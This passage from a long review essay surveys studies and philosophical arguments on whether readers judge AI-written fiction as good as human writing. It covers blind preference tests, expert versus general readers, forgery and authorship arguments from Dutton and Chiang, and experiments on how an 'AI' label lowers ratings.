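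*How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026), a study in Japan, used the openings of 25 stories by professional and amateur writers, one of whom belonged to the research team. The openings were about 300 to 500 Japanese syllables long, and each had four possible endings: the writer's own, one by ChatGPT-4 with no guidance, one by ChatGPT-4 with detailed instructions, and one that ChatGPT-4 and a person produced together. The 58 judges, who had backgrounds in literature or creative writing, ranked the endings. First place earned 10 points, followed by 7, 4 and 1.

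The joint endings averaged 5.8 points per story, the human ones 5.6, the detailed-instruction ones 5.4 and the unguided ones 5.2. Only the gap between the joint and unguided endings was statistically clear. Scores for the human endings were the most spread out. Those endings drew both the highest praise and the harshest rejection, while the joint endings rarely offended anyone but struck focus group members as unoriginal. The averages don't show this difference, which could matter a lot commercially because people buy the novels they expect to love. A book that a tenth of readers adore can outsell one that all of them rate as fairly good.

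### Why trained and general readers disagree

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, look at the reasons the same 28 writers and a smaller group of 131 general readers gave for their choices. The general readers praised writing that "flows well" or was easy to follow, and they often called a passage moving without saying why. One of them complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences, were "so unbearably long". The trained writers quoted particular lines and discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery, and whether the passage explained too much.

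The trained writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among judges, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On quality, the trained writers' kappa in the main study was 0.41 before the models were fine-tuned and 0.67 after, while the general readers' was 0.08 and 0.12. General readers disagree about almost every pair, and their weak preference for machine prose shows up only when many choices are added together.

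Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, wanted to know whether different tastes could explain why earlier studies had contradicted one another. They reanalysed five sets of data with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. A program measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how much the emotional tone shifts. The underlying idea is that a reader's liking for a story is a weighted sum:

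liking = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₇*x*₁₇

Each *x* is the story's score on one feature, and each *w* is how much the reader cares about that feature. Two people can read the same story correctly and still reach opposite verdicts because their weights differ. A weighted sum predicted choices less well than a more flexible method, so the researchers trained a separate predictive model for each reader and used it to work out how much each feature mattered to that reader.

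They then sorted the readers by these weights, without using information about their training, and two groups emerged. The first was mainly ordinary readers, who responded most to sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The second was mainly critics and professional writers, who gave more weight to range of themes, rhythm and changes of mood. The stories that experts favoured were less cheerful on average, and their neighbouring sentences were less closely related in meaning. A program that writes smooth, upbeat and connected prose will do better with the first group than with the second.

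The share of choices that went to the machine in four of the five sets seems to fit this very well:

| Readers | Human writers | Machine | Machine preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 58% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23% |
| 6 critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
| 7 critics and writers | Authors of *New Yorker* stories | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | 2% |

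But the human writers differed as well as the readers. The business students compared a machine with average writers, and the critics compared one with some of the best. Any reader might have preferred Pron. The comparison between the two groups of readers has the same problem. Each group read a different set of stories, so a difference between the readers could partly reflect a difference between the stories. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish causes.

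In the study of fifty authors, experts and general readers judged the same pairs, so their disagreement did not come from reading different texts. On quality, experts preferred the instructed models' writing 27 percent of the time, and general readers 57 percent. After fine-tuning, those figures rose to 58 and 70 percent, narrowing the gap from 30 points to 12. Experts may well have a different idea of good writing, but part of the original gap was probably due to their low tolerance for a few chatbot habits that fine-tuning can remove.

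Expert readers can also prefer writing because it is easy to read. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers some weeks later and showed them AI-written excerpts they had chosen over human ones. One writer was "pretty horrified". Another admitted to looking mainly for readability and worried that they had passed over something newer and stranger.

### Are these tests measuring quality?

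Read thinks that most people who take such a test want to prefer the human text, so they guess which one is human by how it sounds and then call it better. On this account, they prefer the machine's text because they have the wrong idea of what machines sound like. Once they learn to associate smooth prose with chatbots, they may start to prefer clumsy sentences.

This is plausible for the Times quiz, which told people that each pair contained a machine-written passage. It is less plausible for the Italian test. Farrell did not tell the volunteers that AI was involved, and only one of them mentioned the possibility, but the machine's stories still did at least as well as Moravia's. With only 18 readers, this is weak evidence. Guessing isn't needed to explain why people like prose that is easy to read, and knowing the author also changes opinions. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories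 higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes a study by Sears and Weisberg in which readers often rated machine-written stories higher until they learned who had written them.

Read also observes that chatbots are trained on this kind of contest. People choose the better of two answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what they chose. A model could therefore learn to make a good first impression without learning much else. That is a fair worry about the quiz and Lawrence's test, but it doesn't explain the strongest result, because the models the trained writers preferred had received their extra training on novels and memoirs, not on people's choices between answers.

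Critics could say that general readers mistake ease of reading for quality. That may be true of literature, but it matters little to the pessimists' argument, which is about what buyers will accept. A publisher of holiday thrillers sells ease of reading, among other things. The objection is stronger if readers who enjoy an easy page get bored over a whole book. None of these tests can rule that out, because no participant read for long enough.

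People who volunteer for an online quiz are not a representative sample of book buyers, and having 86,000 of them instead of 800 does not change that. Readers paid through Prolific are not much more like people choosing a novel with their own money. Hand-picking of flattering examples is less of a concern. Porter and Machery used the first poems they generated, and each fine-tuned model in the study of fifty authors wrote only one excerpt. Farrell's two stories, however, came from a larger set made for an earlier experiment.

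### From a page to a novel

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns longer works. FlowingData (2026) objects that the Times passages were too short to require sustained coherence, and expects that longer ones would favour human writers for now. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend their 450-word passages by arguing that a novelist has to sustain voice and style on every page, so a page is a fair sample of both. But a page cannot show how well a writer handles plot or develops a character over ten chapters. Chakrabarty and colleagues also write that the models of the time could not keep a long narrative coherent without help, though a person could guide a model through a book piece by piece. Asano and Bastos cite research that similarly found models losing track of earlier events and details about the characters.

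None of these studies compares whole novels, which would be expensive to do. Reading two 100,000-word novels at 200 words a minute takes almost 17 hours. At $15 an hour, about what the general readers earned in the study of fifty authors, one comparison would cost $250. Those readers made 1,890 judgments about the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts alone. The same number of judgments about novels would cost roughly $470,000, not including payment for the human novels.

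Every model in these tests is also older than the best ones now on sale. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and even Claude Opus 4.5 came out well before Claude Fable 5.2. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected models to manage long narratives eventually, and newer models can probably handle longer pieces. It is harder to guess whether trained readers would now like a chatbot's ordinary style any better. Training GPT-4o differently was enough to make them like its writing, without a new generation of model. A commenter on the *[Hot take]* post argues that makers of chatbots choose to make them bland and could reverse that choice. Companies whose customers mostly want clear emails may have little reason to change it.

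## Whether human authorship is part of a text's worth

A blind comparison hides who wrote each text, which is fair only if authorship is no part of what makes a text good. Many writers think it is part. If they are right, buyers might refuse a machine's novels even if those novels won every blind comparison. The pessimists' argument depends on buyers accepting them. Long before chatbots existed, philosophers of art were debating a simpler version of this question. They asked what is wrong with a forgery if it looks as good as a masterpiece.

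### The perfect forgery

After the First World War the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren failed to impress the critics, so he set out to fool them with a fake Vermeer. He used badger-hair brushes so that no modern bristle stuck in the paint would give him away. He crushed his own lapis lazuli, painted on old canvases and worked out how to make the surface crack convincingly. In 1937 a Rotterdam museum unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, and a leading authority on Dutch painting called it Vermeer's masterpiece. Van Meegeren had meant to reveal the trick, but forgery paid so well that he went on to paint more than a dozen fakes. One of them reached Hermann Göring's collection. After the war the Dutch tried him for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and he defended himself by confessing that he had painted it.

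The philosopher Alfred Lessing and the novelist Arthur Koestler both argued that discovering a picture is a forgery makes no aesthetic difference. The picture looked the same after the confession as before, so anyone who had found it beautiful had no reason to stop. Koestler thought that people who want only the original, when they can't tell it from a copy, are confused or snobbish. Lessing agreed that van Meegeren lacked originality, since Vermeer had worked out that style centuries earlier, but he treated this as a fact about the history of art and not as a flaw in the picture. *Is a forgery ‘worth’ less than an authentic work of art?* (Neil, 2014) recounts that the critic Blake Gopnik went further, describing fakes as works that the original artists "happened not to have gotten around to" making. That is also a fair description of a page in Marilynne Robinson's style from a model trained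 on her books.

In *Artistic Crimes*, the philosopher Denis Dutton describes a listener called Smith who marvels at the speed and control of a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*. His friend Jones then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. Smith loses his enthusiasm, though he had heard nothing wrong with the recording. Dutton thinks Smith is right to be disappointed, because he was admiring something he thought a pianist had done with ten fingers. On this view, a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement, and using a false name is only one way of doing that.

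Older attitudes to forgery fit this account better than one might expect. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the Renaissance biographer Giorgio Vasari wrote that Michelangelo carved a Cupid, then had it buried and "rediscovered" as an antique. Vasari apparently didn't mind the deception and saw it as proof of Michelangelo's supreme skill, so he too was judging an achievement.

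Readers who feel cheated by machine-written text might object only to being deceived about who wrote it. Forgery always involves such deception, but machine-written text doesn't have to, since a publisher can print "written by a computer program" on the cover. To test whether the missing author also matters, suppose that a person and a program happen to produce the same words and the reader knows which is which.

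A reader loses very little if a machine wrote a recipe. "Bake for forty minutes" implies that somebody once did so and found the cake done, but anyone with an oven can check. It is less clear whether the reader of a machine-written thriller loses anything. The novelist Lionel Shriver asked in The Spectator in 2026 whether it matters if a machine wrote a novel that readers find entertaining. Her example was *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that averaged 3.5 stars on the review site Goodreads. Its publisher dropped the book after readers complained that the prose looked machine-written. The author blamed a hired editor. Human authorship plainly matters in a memoir of grief, because a sentence such as "I slept in his coat for a month" can be true of a human author but not of a machine. A condolence note may say little more than "I am so sorry", and the bereaved person keeps it because of who sent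 it.

### A work is an achievement

Dutton's view of forgery can be turned into an argument about machine-written text:

1. A work of art is partly a performance, something a person did under certain limits and could have failed at.
2. Appreciating the work includes appreciating what that person did.
3. When a program writes a text, nobody has done the writing.
4. So the text lacks part of the worth that the same words would have had if a person had written them.

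Dutton supports the first two premises with paintings of the Madonna. Convention in fifteenth-century Italy required a red robe and a blue cloak, colours that are hard to harmonise. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, and Filippino Lippi completely covered the robe with the cloak. A viewer who doesn't know the convention sees pleasant colours but not how each painter got around a problem. Dutton also discusses John Dewey's example of an object that people enjoy as a primitive artifact until they learn that it formed naturally. They can still call it jagged or graceful, but not witty or economical.

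Much literary praise uses words like "witty" that imply a person at work. In May 2026 a story by Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean round of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, with praise for "the confidence and restraint of its voice", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Within days, people online alleged that a program had written it. If that had been true, "restraint" would have been the wrong word for the same text, because nobody would have held anything back. But the Commonwealth Foundation investigated, concluded that Nazir had not used AI and named him the overall winner, according to Dancey-Downs's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*.

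Lessing's objection that readers judge the words, which don't change, applies here too. Michel (2026), in *Of Course It's Fair to Judge AI Outputs Differently than Human Art*, doubts that people who say this believe it, since most of them would think less of a novel on learning that its author had plagiarised much of it, or of an athlete on learning that he cheated. Both examples involve a lie, though, so they mainly show that deception changes people's verdicts. Michel's better example is a photograph mistaken for a photorealistic painting. The viewer is less impressed on learning that it is a photograph, even if the mistake is corrected at once, but may like the image just as much.

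Dutton separates enjoying a work from admiring it, and says admiration also involves esteem. The argument from achievement seems convincing about admiration, but it is no reason to enjoy a work less. Dutton goes further and claims that when a work's maker has radically misrepresented the achievement, it is no longer the same work of art. Even if he is right, a commuter who wants a distracting thriller may not care.

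The third premise is also too simple, because somebody usually does something. Dutton expected listeners to start admiring the engineers if sped-up recordings became normal, and he had no objection to that. The Prix Pascal (2026), a French competition for fiction written with AI, works on much the same principle. Its organisers write in their manifesto that a machine's ability to produce a text proves nothing, and that they reward what an author achieves beyond that. Entrants must submit their prompts and an account of their process. Dancey-Downs calls the prize a "dispiriting provocation", but its founders are also looking for human achievement.

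If this argument is right about readers, learning that a machine wrote a text should lower their opinion of the skill involved more than it lowers their enjoyment. Their opinion of the skill should drop a lot for a sonnet sequence, which is obviously difficult to write, and hardly at all for a recipe. It should drop less if they also learn that a person worked hard on the text.

### A text needs someone who means it

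The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, argues from the nature of language instead:

1. Using language means communicating, which requires an intention to communicate.
2. A language model has no such intention.
3. So when a model writes a text by itself, nobody is telling the reader anything.
4. Readers want somebody to be telling them something.
5. So the text lacks something they want, however good the words are.

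Chiang notes that ChatGPT will readily produce "I am happy to see you" but isn't happy to see anyone, whereas a dog can communicate that it is happy to see you without any words. His best example is an advertisement that Google showed during the 2024 Olympics, in which a father uses the company's AI to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Google withdrew the ad after a backlash. The girl's own letter would probably have read like countless others, so a loss of quality can hardly have been what upset viewers. Such a letter is worth having because a child means it. The novelist Joanne Harris, in *On why we write stories, and while we should reject gen-AI*, extends the idea to all art, which she traces to an early wish to tell other people "I made this. I was here."

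Philosophers could dispute the second premise, especially for programs that pursue goals over many steps. But the argument requires only a weaker claim, that when a program writes "I am so sorry", the words do not come from a friend who is sorry, whatever else may be happening inside the program.

A more serious difficulty is that many valued works have unknown or collective authors. Nobody knows who composed *Beowulf*, and folk songs changed as they passed from singer to singer, so perhaps no one person ever intended the final wording. One reply is that readers need to know only that people made the work, not who they were. Dutton makes a similar point about traditions that pay less attention to individual artists, arguing that Chinese critics would still care whether someone had carved a stone or a brook had worn it smooth.

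That reply saves *Beowulf*, but the folk song suggests a change to the argument. Each singer can mean the words without having written them. Greeting cards work in the same way: the sender picks a stranger's words, and the recipient knows it and doesn't mind. Chiang accepts this, though he adds that copying the card's message in one's own handwriting would feel dishonest. By this standard, a widow could value a machine-written condolence note much as she values a card, provided that the sender had read it, meant it and not posed as its author. A note that the sender never read would be worth much less to her. (She might also wonder why a friend couldn't spare ten minutes to write, but that concerns what a text shows about the person who signs it.)

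Fiction is a harder case, since a narrator's feelings need not be the author's. In March 2025 OpenAI published a machine-written story about AI and grief, narrated by a machine. The British novelist Jeanette Winterson defended it in *OpenAI's short story is beautiful* (2025). In *Can OpenAI do creative writing?*, Ingram, who also thought the story was pretty good, quotes Winterson's view that machines cannot feel but can be "taught what feeling feels like". Winterson thought the story's beauty lay in its "understanding of its lack of understanding".

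Winterson's defence of that particular story is a good one, because the machine narrator admits it cannot grieve. A memoir of grief by the same model would be a fraud. Chiang later said in the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025) that using language models to write about language models might open up some creative possibilities. He compared their potential to that of scanography, a niche kind of art made with digital scanners. Winterson's defence may not apply to much beyond language models writing about language models.

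If the argument from communication is right, readers should mind a machine author most in a condolence note or a memoir, less in a thriller, and hardly at all in a recipe, regardless of how much skill each takes to write. They should also mind a condolence note ghostwritten by a person almost as much as one written by a machine.

### Art is made of choices

Chiang's other argument concerns how much of a work its maker decided:

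1. Art results from a lot of choices. A 10,000-word story contains roughly 10,000.
2. A 100-word prompt contains roughly 100.
3. The program fills in the rest with an average of other writers' choices, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative.
4. So the result is not interesting art, and the person who typed the prompt can't take credit for most of it.

Chiang admits that the counting is an oversimplification, but he argues that small choices matter as much as large ones, even in popular fiction. He doubts that a good thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with another that had the same meaning. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the words, and readers can test it without knowing who chose them. Chiang wrote in 2024 that machine-written fiction was terrible. Trained writers have since preferred a fine-tuned model's pages to those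 of human imitators, so they evidently didn't find the model's pages especially bland. Those pages may still be "derivative," since the assignment was to imitate.

Two texts with the same words also pose a problem for the argument. If choices matter because of the words they produce, the two texts are equally good. If choices matter because a person made them, this is the argument from achievement.

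Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, objects that some celebrated artists deliberately gave up control. One well-known collage came from dropping strips of paper and pasting them where they fell, and Samuel Beckett and John Cage used chance in composing texts. Monet, judged by the number of brushstrokes, would rank below the academic painters of his day. The account of authorship in Irvin (2005), *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art*, would cover such cases. Irvin argues that artists who copy other people's work outright are still authors because they bear ultimate responsibility for the aims they pursue through it, whereas forgery itself sets a forger's main aims. On that account, a person might become the author of a machine-written text by making only a few choices.

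Chiang concedes that people can also make thousands of choices while directing a program. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to get twenty for an exhibition. Chiang is willing to call someone who works like this an artist. He says that a novelist who typed 100,000 words of instructions to get a different 100,000 words might also deserve to be called the author. But he doubts that companies want to build a tool that needs so much input, since they market their programs as producing far more than the user puts in.

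Writers who use an ordinary chatbot can still make some of a story's choices themselves. Suppose the sentences of a 10,000-word story average fifteen words, and the writer asks for eight versions of each and picks one. The writer then reads 80,000 words and makes about 670 choices, which is far more than the 100 in a prompt but far fewer than the 10,000 in writing the whole story. Picking one of eight sentences is also arguably a smaller choice than composing one. Rewriting the sentences would add many more choices.

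Some prize-winning writers already work in this middle ground. According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, the Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, a Japanese prize that allows AI, received 2,107 entries for its 2026 round, of which the organisers counted 491, or 23 percent, as partly AI-created. One winner, Shamizui, apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease. Another, Rino Takinouchi, started with ChatGPT material, corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic, and changed the ending. En Shijima, who also won, said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing". Chiang's argument applies well to someone who types one prompt and accepts the result, but hardly at all to Takinouchi.

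If readers care about choices, they should mark a text down less the more a person shaped it. An "AI-assisted" label would then give them very little information, since it covers both Shamizui's disease and Takinouchi's rewritten draft.

### Cases that separate the arguments

All three arguments predict that readers will think less of a novel that came from a single prompt, so an experiment that compares only the labels "human" and "AI" cannot show which argument is right. The table covers cases that would be more informative and gives what each argument predicts when readers know the facts and compare the text with one that the signer wrote alone.

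| Text | Achievement | Communication | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal poem from one prompt, which the sender reads and means | Worth less | Worth about the same | Worth less |
| A novel that someone spent a year directing and revising with a program | Slightly less | About the same | Slightly less |
| A poem of sympathy by a hired human poet, which the sender never read | About the same | Worth less | About the same |

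Readers may also rate machine-written text lower for reasons unrelated to any of these arguments. Some will expect it to be bad. Others, like Harris, are angry that AI companies trained their models on writers' work, often without consent. A reader who refuses a machine-written thriller for that reason might accept the same thriller from a company that had paid the writers whose work it used, even though the book would still have no human author.

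## What readers say and pay when told a machine wrote it

The arguments about authorship give readers reasons to think less of machine-written text, but they don't show how much less, or whether readers will also spend less on it. Researchers have tested both, mostly by showing readers the same words under different labels, as in the byline experiments on news. On average, readers rate a text a few percent lower when it is labeled as machine-written. In two experiments that asked readers to give up money or time, the label made no measurable difference, although those experiments were very different from buying a book.

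### From no effect to a 6 percent penalty

In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) first tested short prose, having ChatGPT write a factual and a fictional piece on each of three subjects: the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance and the Mona Lisa. Each of 1,383 Americans read one piece of 500 to 600 words, labelled as written by either ChatGPT or "an author", and rated its quality, its creativity and their enjoyment from 1 to 7. The label made no reliable difference to any of the ratings for either the factual or the fictional pieces.

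Next, 1,342 people read a ChatGPT poem about impermanence, regret or memory. Ratings were 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations lower when the label named ChatGPT instead of "a poet". Enjoyment fell mostly for poems in the first person, even though the third-person versions were otherwise almost identical. The team's explanation was that people object to a machine author when the text seems to come from human experience. Chiang's argument about communication would imply much the same, since no one feels the regret when a program writes "I regret".

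That explanation has not held up very well. By June 2024 the same team had run 16 experiments on creative writing, with 27,491 participants in total according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, reports that disclosing AI use lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 percent. Most of the later experiments used prose, and the penalty also appeared there, in both the first and third person.

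Chance is one possible reason the first experiment found no effect. By a rough calculation, a study with 1,383 readers would miss an effect as small as the poems' effect on enjoyment about a quarter of the time. The team left a pilot experiment, apparently this one, out of its average because the pilot included non-fiction, but reports similar results when it is included.

A penalty of 6.2 percent is small. It would lower a story's score from 5 out of 7 to about 4.7. But in most of the experiments, the alternative label credited the text to "a participant in a prior study", so readers were favoring an unknown amateur over a machine. They might favor a famous author a good deal more.

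Readers also marked down prize-winning stories when the label credited an AI model. The last of the 16 experiments tested this with 1,572 readers and five stories that won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. The penalty therefore doesn't seem to depend on the label drawing attention to faults in ChatGPT's writing that readers would otherwise forgive. A false rumour that a machine wrote a good story can apparently make people like it less, which is bad news for human writers who come under suspicion, as Jamir Nazir did after winning his prize.

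### Attempts to remove the penalty

The team spent most of its experiments looking for something that would make the penalty larger or smaller.

| What the researchers varied | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person text | Larger for enjoyment of first-person poems, with only a weak sign of this in prose |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
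| Asking readers to judge artistry or objective quality | No reliable change |
| Having readers first read about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | No reliable change |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender or a picture | Larger in one experiment, no reliable change in four others |
| Describing the AI as a person's tool or collaborator | No reliable reduction |

Some of these changes worked once, but the effects mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated those experiments. With 16 experiments and several ratings in many of them, a few differences will pass the usual statistical test by chance. "We threw everything at it," Berg told Michigan Ross, calling the penalty "incredibly 'sticky'".

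In an earlier study, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) examined how absorbed people become in a story, which psychologists call narrative transportation. Among 325 readers, those told that an AI had written a piece of contemporary fiction were less absorbed in it. A second experiment with 489 readers found the same for contemporary fiction but no difference for science fiction, perhaps because a machine author seems to suit that genre. The penalty for stories about aliens and robots was erratic in the later experiments, so it would be risky to base a publishing strategy on this finding.

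The evidence for the loss of absorption looks stronger. Chu and Liu (2024) tested stories of the kind social scientists use to change people's attitudes, and in three experiments an AI label made readers less absorbed and more inclined to argue with the story. ChatGPT's stories often absorbed readers as much as human-written ones did, so the drop came from the label rather than the writing.

The experiments most relevant to working writers are those on shared authorship, since many writers may use AI for part of a job. In one, 665 readers were told that their story came from a person, an AI model, or a person using an AI model. Both AI labels lowered the story's appeal, by amounts too close to tell apart. For the prize-winning stories, the drop was 0.393 points with the AI-only label and 0.390 with the label for a person using AI.

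This seems to count against the arguments from achievement and from choice, which predict a smaller penalty when a person did more of the work. But "using an AI model" is as vague a label as "AI-assisted", and readers who know nothing else may assume that the AI did most of the work. In a fairer test, readers would learn what the person did, for instance that she wrote four drafts and used the program only to check the last one. For now, a writer who admits to a little help under a vague label risks about the same penalty as one who admits to doing none of the writing.

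### Authenticity and effort

When the team asked readers about more than quality, the AI label lowered almost everything. Readers thought the text less authentic and less meaningful, and believed that less work had gone into it. The researchers tried to find out which of these beliefs could account for the lower ratings, using a method called mediation analysis. In simplified form, they fitted an equation like this one:

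rating = *a* + *b* × (AI label) + *c* × (authenticity)

The label counts as 1 if it names an AI and 0 if it names a person. Without the authenticity term, *b* is the penalty for the AI label. Adding the term makes *b* the difference between the two labels among readers who found the text equally authentic. If *b* falls to about zero, the label predicts nothing beyond what the authenticity score already predicts. This happened in every experiment in which the researchers measured authenticity, so they favour authenticity as the explanation.

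I find this kind of mediation analysis easy to overrate because readers report both scores themselves. Someone who dislikes AI may give low scores for both authenticity and appeal for that reason alone, which would produce the same result even if authenticity had no effect on appeal. Readers could also mean different things by "authentic", either that somebody felt what the poem describes or that somebody put work into it.

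Labels have a clearer effect on how much effort readers think a story took. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave people one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked how long the author had spent writing and refining it. The typical guess was 148 minutes when the label named a human writer, 75 minutes when there was no label and 6 minutes when it named Claude. People who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who knew a machine had written it.

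The results for *The Endless Summer*, one of the two stories, cast doubt on the idea that readers enjoy a story less because they think it took less work. Given the link between guessed writing time and enjoyment, the AI label should have lowered enjoyment of it by about one point out of seven, but readers enjoyed it very slightly more under Claude's name, with an average of 4.88 against 4.79. The link may exist partly because people who have just enjoyed a story will probably guess that it took longer to write.

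Something similar may explain an odd result in one of the 16 experiments, where the AI label appeared to raise ratings once the researchers took perceived effort into account. Readers who believe that ChatGPT worked as hard as a person are unusual, and quite possibly like ChatGPT more than most people do. To settle this, researchers would have to change how much effort readers believe went into a text while keeping the author the same.

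### How much the label matters beside the text

Researchers have to vary both the label and the writing to compare their effects, as Graefe and colleagues did with news. Sears and Weisberg, psychologists at Villanova University, did the same with fiction in 2026, using three stories by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports that each of 1,682 adults read one of the six stories. The Beijing newspaper 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) adds that half the readers were told correctly whether a person or AI wrote their story, and half were told the opposite.

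The machine's stories won on average, and so did the human label. An Italian newspaper's report, Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), gives the sizes. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement, and a human label raised the ratings of those stories by a further 3 percent. (Il Foglio also has everyone reading all six stories, which contradicts the other two accounts.)

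Suppose that 3 percent is the whole gap between the two labels, that it applies to both kinds of story, and that the two effects simply add up. If a human story with an AI label scores 100 for quality, the four combinations look like this:

| | Label: AI | Label: human |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written story | 100 | 103 |
| ChatGPT story | 106 | 109 |

If the 3 percent is the full gap between labels, ChatGPT's stories beat the human stories by 106 to 103 when both are labelled honestly. If it is instead a rise over the average for both labels, the full gap is about 6 percent, the same as in the 16 experiments, and honest labelling produces a tie. Under both readings, a machine's story under a human name, the combination a dishonest publisher would choose, should rate highest, and The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that such stories did.

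False labels were easy to believe because readers could hardly tell the human and machine stories apart. Sears and Weisberg showed another 905 people a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and asked which was which. Participants answered correctly about 40 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in the other. Familiarity with fiction didn't help, though experience with AI systems did. All of these results rest on three pairs of stories, however. Three stronger human stories could easily have reversed the result for the text, but would be less likely to change the result for the label.

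Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used a much larger set of texts. They took 30 pieces from the English translation of *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one dull anecdote about a man on a bus in 99 ways, including as a sonnet, as a dream and in Cockney. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each piece from a one-line instruction. Then 556 people each judged five pairs, choosing the version that better matched the named style.

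Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3 percent of the time. True labels lowered that figure to 47.8 percent, and swapped labels raised it by about as much, to 61.5 percent. The true labels thus turned a modest lead into a near tie, which is roughly what happened to ChatGPT's stories under the less favourable reading of Sears and Weisberg.

Naming Queneau in the human label weakens the comparison, because he invented the exercises and readers might reasonably trust him to know what a good one looks like. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and got a similar shift, but only when language models did the judging. It is therefore unclear how much of the human readers' shift came from respect for human authors in general and how much from respect for Queneau.

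Labels swayed the models more than they swayed people. Thirteen models judged the original pairs, and they chose GPT-4's version 49.4 percent of the time without labels, 29.8 percent with true labels and 64.1 percent with false ones. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn this preference for writing labeled as human from human writing and human feedback during training. People now use models to grade essays and rank creative work, so a student who reports using AI might lose more marks from a program than from a teacher.

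Haverals and Martin call the label's effect on readers' opinions a bias, and Il Foglio goes further, calling the wish for an authentic author "an aesthetic prejudice". That seems too quick if either the argument from achievement or the one from communication is right, since the label then gives readers information relevant to a text's worth. But Haverals and Martin asked only which version better matched a style, and a label should have little influence on that judgment.

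### A study that found no penalty

Todasco and Cesare also collected ratings. They averaged four scores (creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend). The average was 4.72 out of 7 for readers who saw a human author's name and 4.52 for those who saw Claude's. The difference was not statistically significant, so they appear not to have found the penalty in these ratings.

But 4.52 is 4 percent lower than 4.72, which isn't far from the 6.2 percent that the 16 experiments found. It is worth working out whether a study of this size could have detected such a penalty. There were 77 readers in the human-label group, whose scores had a standard deviation of 1.28, and 83 in the AI-label group, with a standard deviation of 1.54. The standard error, which measures how far the difference between the averages would typically stray by chance, is:

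√(1.28²/77 + 1.54²/83) ≈ 0.22

To be statistically significant, a difference here has to be about twice its standard error, or 0.44 points. A true penalty of 6 percent would be only 0.28 points, so the study would have detected it only if chance exaggerated it, which would happen about one time in four. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the study would have needed about 390 readers for each label, almost five times as many as it had.

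The margin of error allows for anything from a 14 percent penalty to a 5 percent bonus for the AI label. Todasco and Cesare say the study was too small to detect effects of this size. It provides reasonable evidence against a very large penalty for short, cheerful stories, but almost none against a small one.

Their third group saw no author's name and gave the lowest average, 4.37. If people disliked machine authorship as such, the anonymous story should have beaten the one by Claude. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, a study of persuasive writing, argue that people rate human work up rather than machine work down. The ordering here supports that idea a little at best, because the differences could be chance and any author's name may make a story look more finished.

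Publishers have a reason to hide machine authorship if readers dislike it. If readers instead favour books they know a person wrote, writers have a reason to advertise that, and an unlabelled book gets no sales benefit even if its author is human.

An average can also hide large differences between readers. A 6 percent penalty might mean that everyone marks the text down by 6 percent, or that one reader in five marks it down by 30 percent and the rest don't mark it down at all. There are signs of the second pattern. In Todasco and Cesare's study, people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story when it was credited to Claude than when it was credited to a person, but the gap disappeared among people who admired AI. Sears and Weisberg also found that people with a better opinion of AI gave higher ratings to stories with an AI label. A publisher could easily accept a split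 like this, because the readers who mind would not be its customers.

### Paying for the end of a story

Readers who disapprove of AI can express that by giving a story a low rating and still buy the book. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, therefore asked 654 Americans to back up their ratings with money and work.

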